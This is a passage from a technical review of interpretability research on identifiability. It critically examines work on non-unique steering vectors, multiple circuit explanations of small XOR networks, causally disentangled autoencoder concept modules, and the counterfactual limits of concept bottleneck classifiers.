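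Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that the pragmatic view implicitly relies on identifiability. Success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail later. They cite a 2025 study in which classifiers built on SAE features failed when the data changed. In their view, the training data had not determined which features should carry over to new data, and a theory of identifiability would have made the failure predictable.

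The reply is correct that a test result needs some reason to generalise, but the reason doesn't have to be a unique set of concepts. It is enough for every explanation that passes the test to give the same answer to the user's question. Someone who only wants more pictures can use either disc model, rotated or not, but someone who wants to change size alone needs the unrotated one. The pragmatic view is therefore reasonable when the tests resemble the eventual use, but risky when no one can test that use in advance.

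Identifiability does not remove that risk either, because new data can violate the theorem's assumptions. But researchers know from the theorem which assumptions to check, such as whether two concepts ever vary separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues leave using their framework to predict failures to future work.

### When several steering vectors have the same effect

Steering vectors are a good case for comparing the two positions, because a vector can work well without being the only one that does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Mahendran Kurapath, argues that the model's output cannot single out one vector. Suppose someone adds a steering vector v to the activations at strength α. To a first approximation, the model's logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) change by

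αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each logit responds to each activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, it belongs to the null space of J. The vectors v and v + v₀ then have the same effect, because J(v + v₀) = Jv.

The algebra is correct, but two further conditions must hold. First, the null space of J must contain a nonzero vector. The size of J does not guarantee this, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a layer has activations. Second, v₀ must be in the null space for every prompt, because J changes with the prompt. A direction that has no effect in a conversation about cooking may affect the output in one about law. The paper's proof assumes a shared null space without showing that one exists.

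Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary across 200 prompts. At three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they find substantial variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. As they partly acknowledge, this doesn't measure the null space of J, because a change along some direction could strongly affect the output even if activations rarely vary along it. If each prompt supplied one list of activations, as their notation suggests, the 200 lists could vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model.

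Their main experiment tested five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they calculated v as the average difference in activations between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v, and used classifiers to compare the resulting texts with those steered by v alone. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

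But a vector at right angles to v is not necessarily in the null space. Suppose a model has two activations and outputs only their sum. Let v = (1, 0). Adding v raises the output by 1. The vector (0, 1) is at right angles to v, but adding it also raises the output by 1. The null space consists of multiples of (1, −1), which is not at right angles to v.

The random vectors may also have been too small to matter. The paper does not state the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles would turn v by less than six degrees, so the experiment would have compared two almost identical vectors.

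An appendix describes a more demanding test, in which the added vector is as long as v. This vector changed the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as v did. A vector in the null space would have changed them by close to zero.

The change was still smaller than when Venkatesh and Kurapath replaced v with a random vector of the same length, which they see as support for their claim. But simple geometry predicts this. The difference between v and an unrelated vector of equal length is about 1.41 times as long as either. If every direction affected the output equally, the ratio of the two changes would be about 0.71 (1/1.41). Four of the five ratios for Qwen are between 0.71 and 0.73, and the fifth is 0.67.

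They also compared two ways of finding a steering vector. The two vectors for sentiment in Llama pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54), but the texts they produced differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. This similarity would be striking only if each vector had a large effect compared with no steering, since two vectors with little effect would also produce similar texts. In a test with familiar prompts, Cohen's d rose to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which is far from negligible. The researchers attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers, but a larger spread in the scores would normally make Cohen's d smaller.

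The experiments therefore do not establish that steering vectors have a large null space. If they did, different vectors would have the same effect on the output, as in the two-activation model. There, subtracting (1, −1) from v = (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which has the same effect as v. A user who wants to raise the output by 1 can add either vector, so non-uniqueness does little harm to control.

When two vectors steer a model equally well, the ambiguity is a bigger problem for explanation than for control. An analyst who found only (1, 0) might say that the model stores the concept in its first activation, while one who found only (0, 1) would say that it uses the second. Given the activations (0, 3), the first analyst would report a value of 0 for the concept and the second a value of 3. A safety monitor built on one of these vectors could therefore raise an alarm when a monitor built on the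 other did not.

### Many explanations of one small network

Interventions inside the network provide more information than its outputs alone, but the results may still be consistent with many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to search systematically for competing explanations. One of these networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

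There are several ways to calculate XOR from simpler logical steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues used two common strategies to find out which steps the network takes.

The first strategy starts with a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the right answers by itself. The analyst then assigns each neuron a logical step consistent with its activations. The search yielded 85 perfectly accurate circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

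The second strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps. The analyst tests a match with an interchange intervention, which replaces an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value for another input, makes the corresponding replacement in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree. For two proposed algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match steps to neurons with a perfect score.

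In this experiment, the factors behind the data are fully known because they are the two inputs. Knowing them does not reveal which intermediate steps the network uses, and passing a demanding causal test does not establish this conclusively either.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect match between algorithm and neurons, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Using sparsity to choose the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. These results give reason to doubt that minimality will identify a network's own algorithm, although Kong and colleagues apply the principle to the causes of data rather than to circuits.

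These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one only adds a neuron to the other. The task also does unusually little to narrow down the explanations, since it has only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Real generators do far more than this, which may rule out many alternatives. But size alone seems unlikely to help. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

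Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. Méloux and colleagues find that many simplified descriptions of the same network pass the usual tests. These claims are compatible because the network still carries out one particular sequence of calculations for each input. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard from causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

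### Building the concepts into the model

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, one can train a new network that has to use them. *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations* (Markham, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) adds a "context module" to a variational autoencoder, just before its decoder. The module turns random noise into one noise term for each concept, calculates the concepts from these terms, and passes them to the decoder, which generates the image. Because the decoder receives all its information through the concepts, they are steps in the model's computation by design.

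The calculation of the concepts is

c = A₀ε

where c lists the concepts, ε lists the noise terms, and the matrix A₀ describes how they are related in ordinary data. The training data also include a separate collection for each concept, in which something has changed that concept from outside. For the collection in which concept j has changed, the module uses a different matrix, Aⱼ, which removes the influence of the other concepts on j. To change two concepts together, a user makes both replacements at once, even though the training data contain no such pictures.

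The table compares the module with the same autoencoder without it, trained on all the collections pooled. The first four columns of numbers show the distance between generated pictures and real ones in which one or two concepts have changed. The last two show reconstruction error, and lower is better in every column.

| Data | One concept: module | One concept: plain | Two concepts: module | Two concepts: plain | Reconstruction: module | Reconstruction: plain |
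|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, independent concepts | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.081 | 0.248 | 0.519 | 0.446 |
| Simple shapes, dependent concepts | 0.116 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.212 | 0.828 | 0.746 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.035 | 0.105 | – | – | 0.135 | 0.139 |
| 3D objects | 0.014 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.528 | 0.559 |

The module is much better at changing one concept. With two concepts, its advantage is large for the simple shapes but small for the 3D objects. Reconstruction is 11% to 16% worse for the simple shapes and slightly better for the other data. When Markham and colleagues gave the module the same pictures without separating the collections, it did worse at changing concepts on every data set, so the extra layers do not explain the gain.

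The main drawback is that the method needs a dataset for each concept in which that concept has changed, which ordinary web images do not provide. Markham and colleagues also prove that interventions on each individual concept make the concepts identifiable, but the proof covers an idealised model that their network only approximates. The module can use several numbers to represent each concept, so those numbers could also carry information that is not part of the concept.

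The method also does not explain existing generators, and the researchers say this is not their aim. They can attach the module to a trained model and train only the module, which saves computing time. But this produces a new model that turns noise into an image differently, so an explanation of the new model may not apply to the original.

### Which models can answer "what if"?

Concept bottleneck classifiers use the same idea. They predict a set of concepts from an image and then base their answer only on those concepts. This makes the last step easy to inspect, but *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that a concept bottleneck does not always allow the model to answer counterfactual questions.

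Their example is a classifier that rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, where smiling can itself raise the cheekbones. If a smiling man with high cheekbones had not smiled, the classifier's rating would depend on whether his cheekbones were still high.

Suppose 60% of smiling people and 30% of other people have high cheekbones. At least two causal models fit these figures:

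- In the first, separate chance factors determine a person's cheekbones with and without a smile. The man's high cheekbones while smiling are then no guide to how they would look otherwise, so the chance that they would still be high is 30%. (The paper gives 20%, but its own probabilities imply 30%.)
- In the second, high cheekbones require a facial structure that 60% of people have, together with either a smile or some other cause that is present in half of people. The man must have the right facial structure, so the chance is 50%.

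The classifier is the same in both cases and its rule is fully known, but the data do not determine the answer. Hwang and colleagues prove a general condition for models that use only labelled concepts. Observational data can determine what would happen if certain concepts changed, but only if every other concept the model uses is unaffected by them. For a classifier that works directly from the pixels, observational data can never determine this, because changing any concept also changes the image.

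The remedy is to leave out cheekbones and use only smiling and gender. The designer can then use the classifier to answer the question about smiling, but the classifier may be less accurate without cheekbones. Hwang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general, since using more concepts never increases the number of "what if" questions a model can be used to answer, and often reduces it. The designer needs to know what each changed concept affects, but not the whole causal graph.

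The difficulty arises for questions about the person, but some questions about the classifier avoid it. We can explain how the classifier uses the concept of a smile by changing the input for smiling, keeping the input for cheekbones fixed and observing the new rating. Predicting how it would rate the same man without a smile also requires knowing how smiles affect faces.
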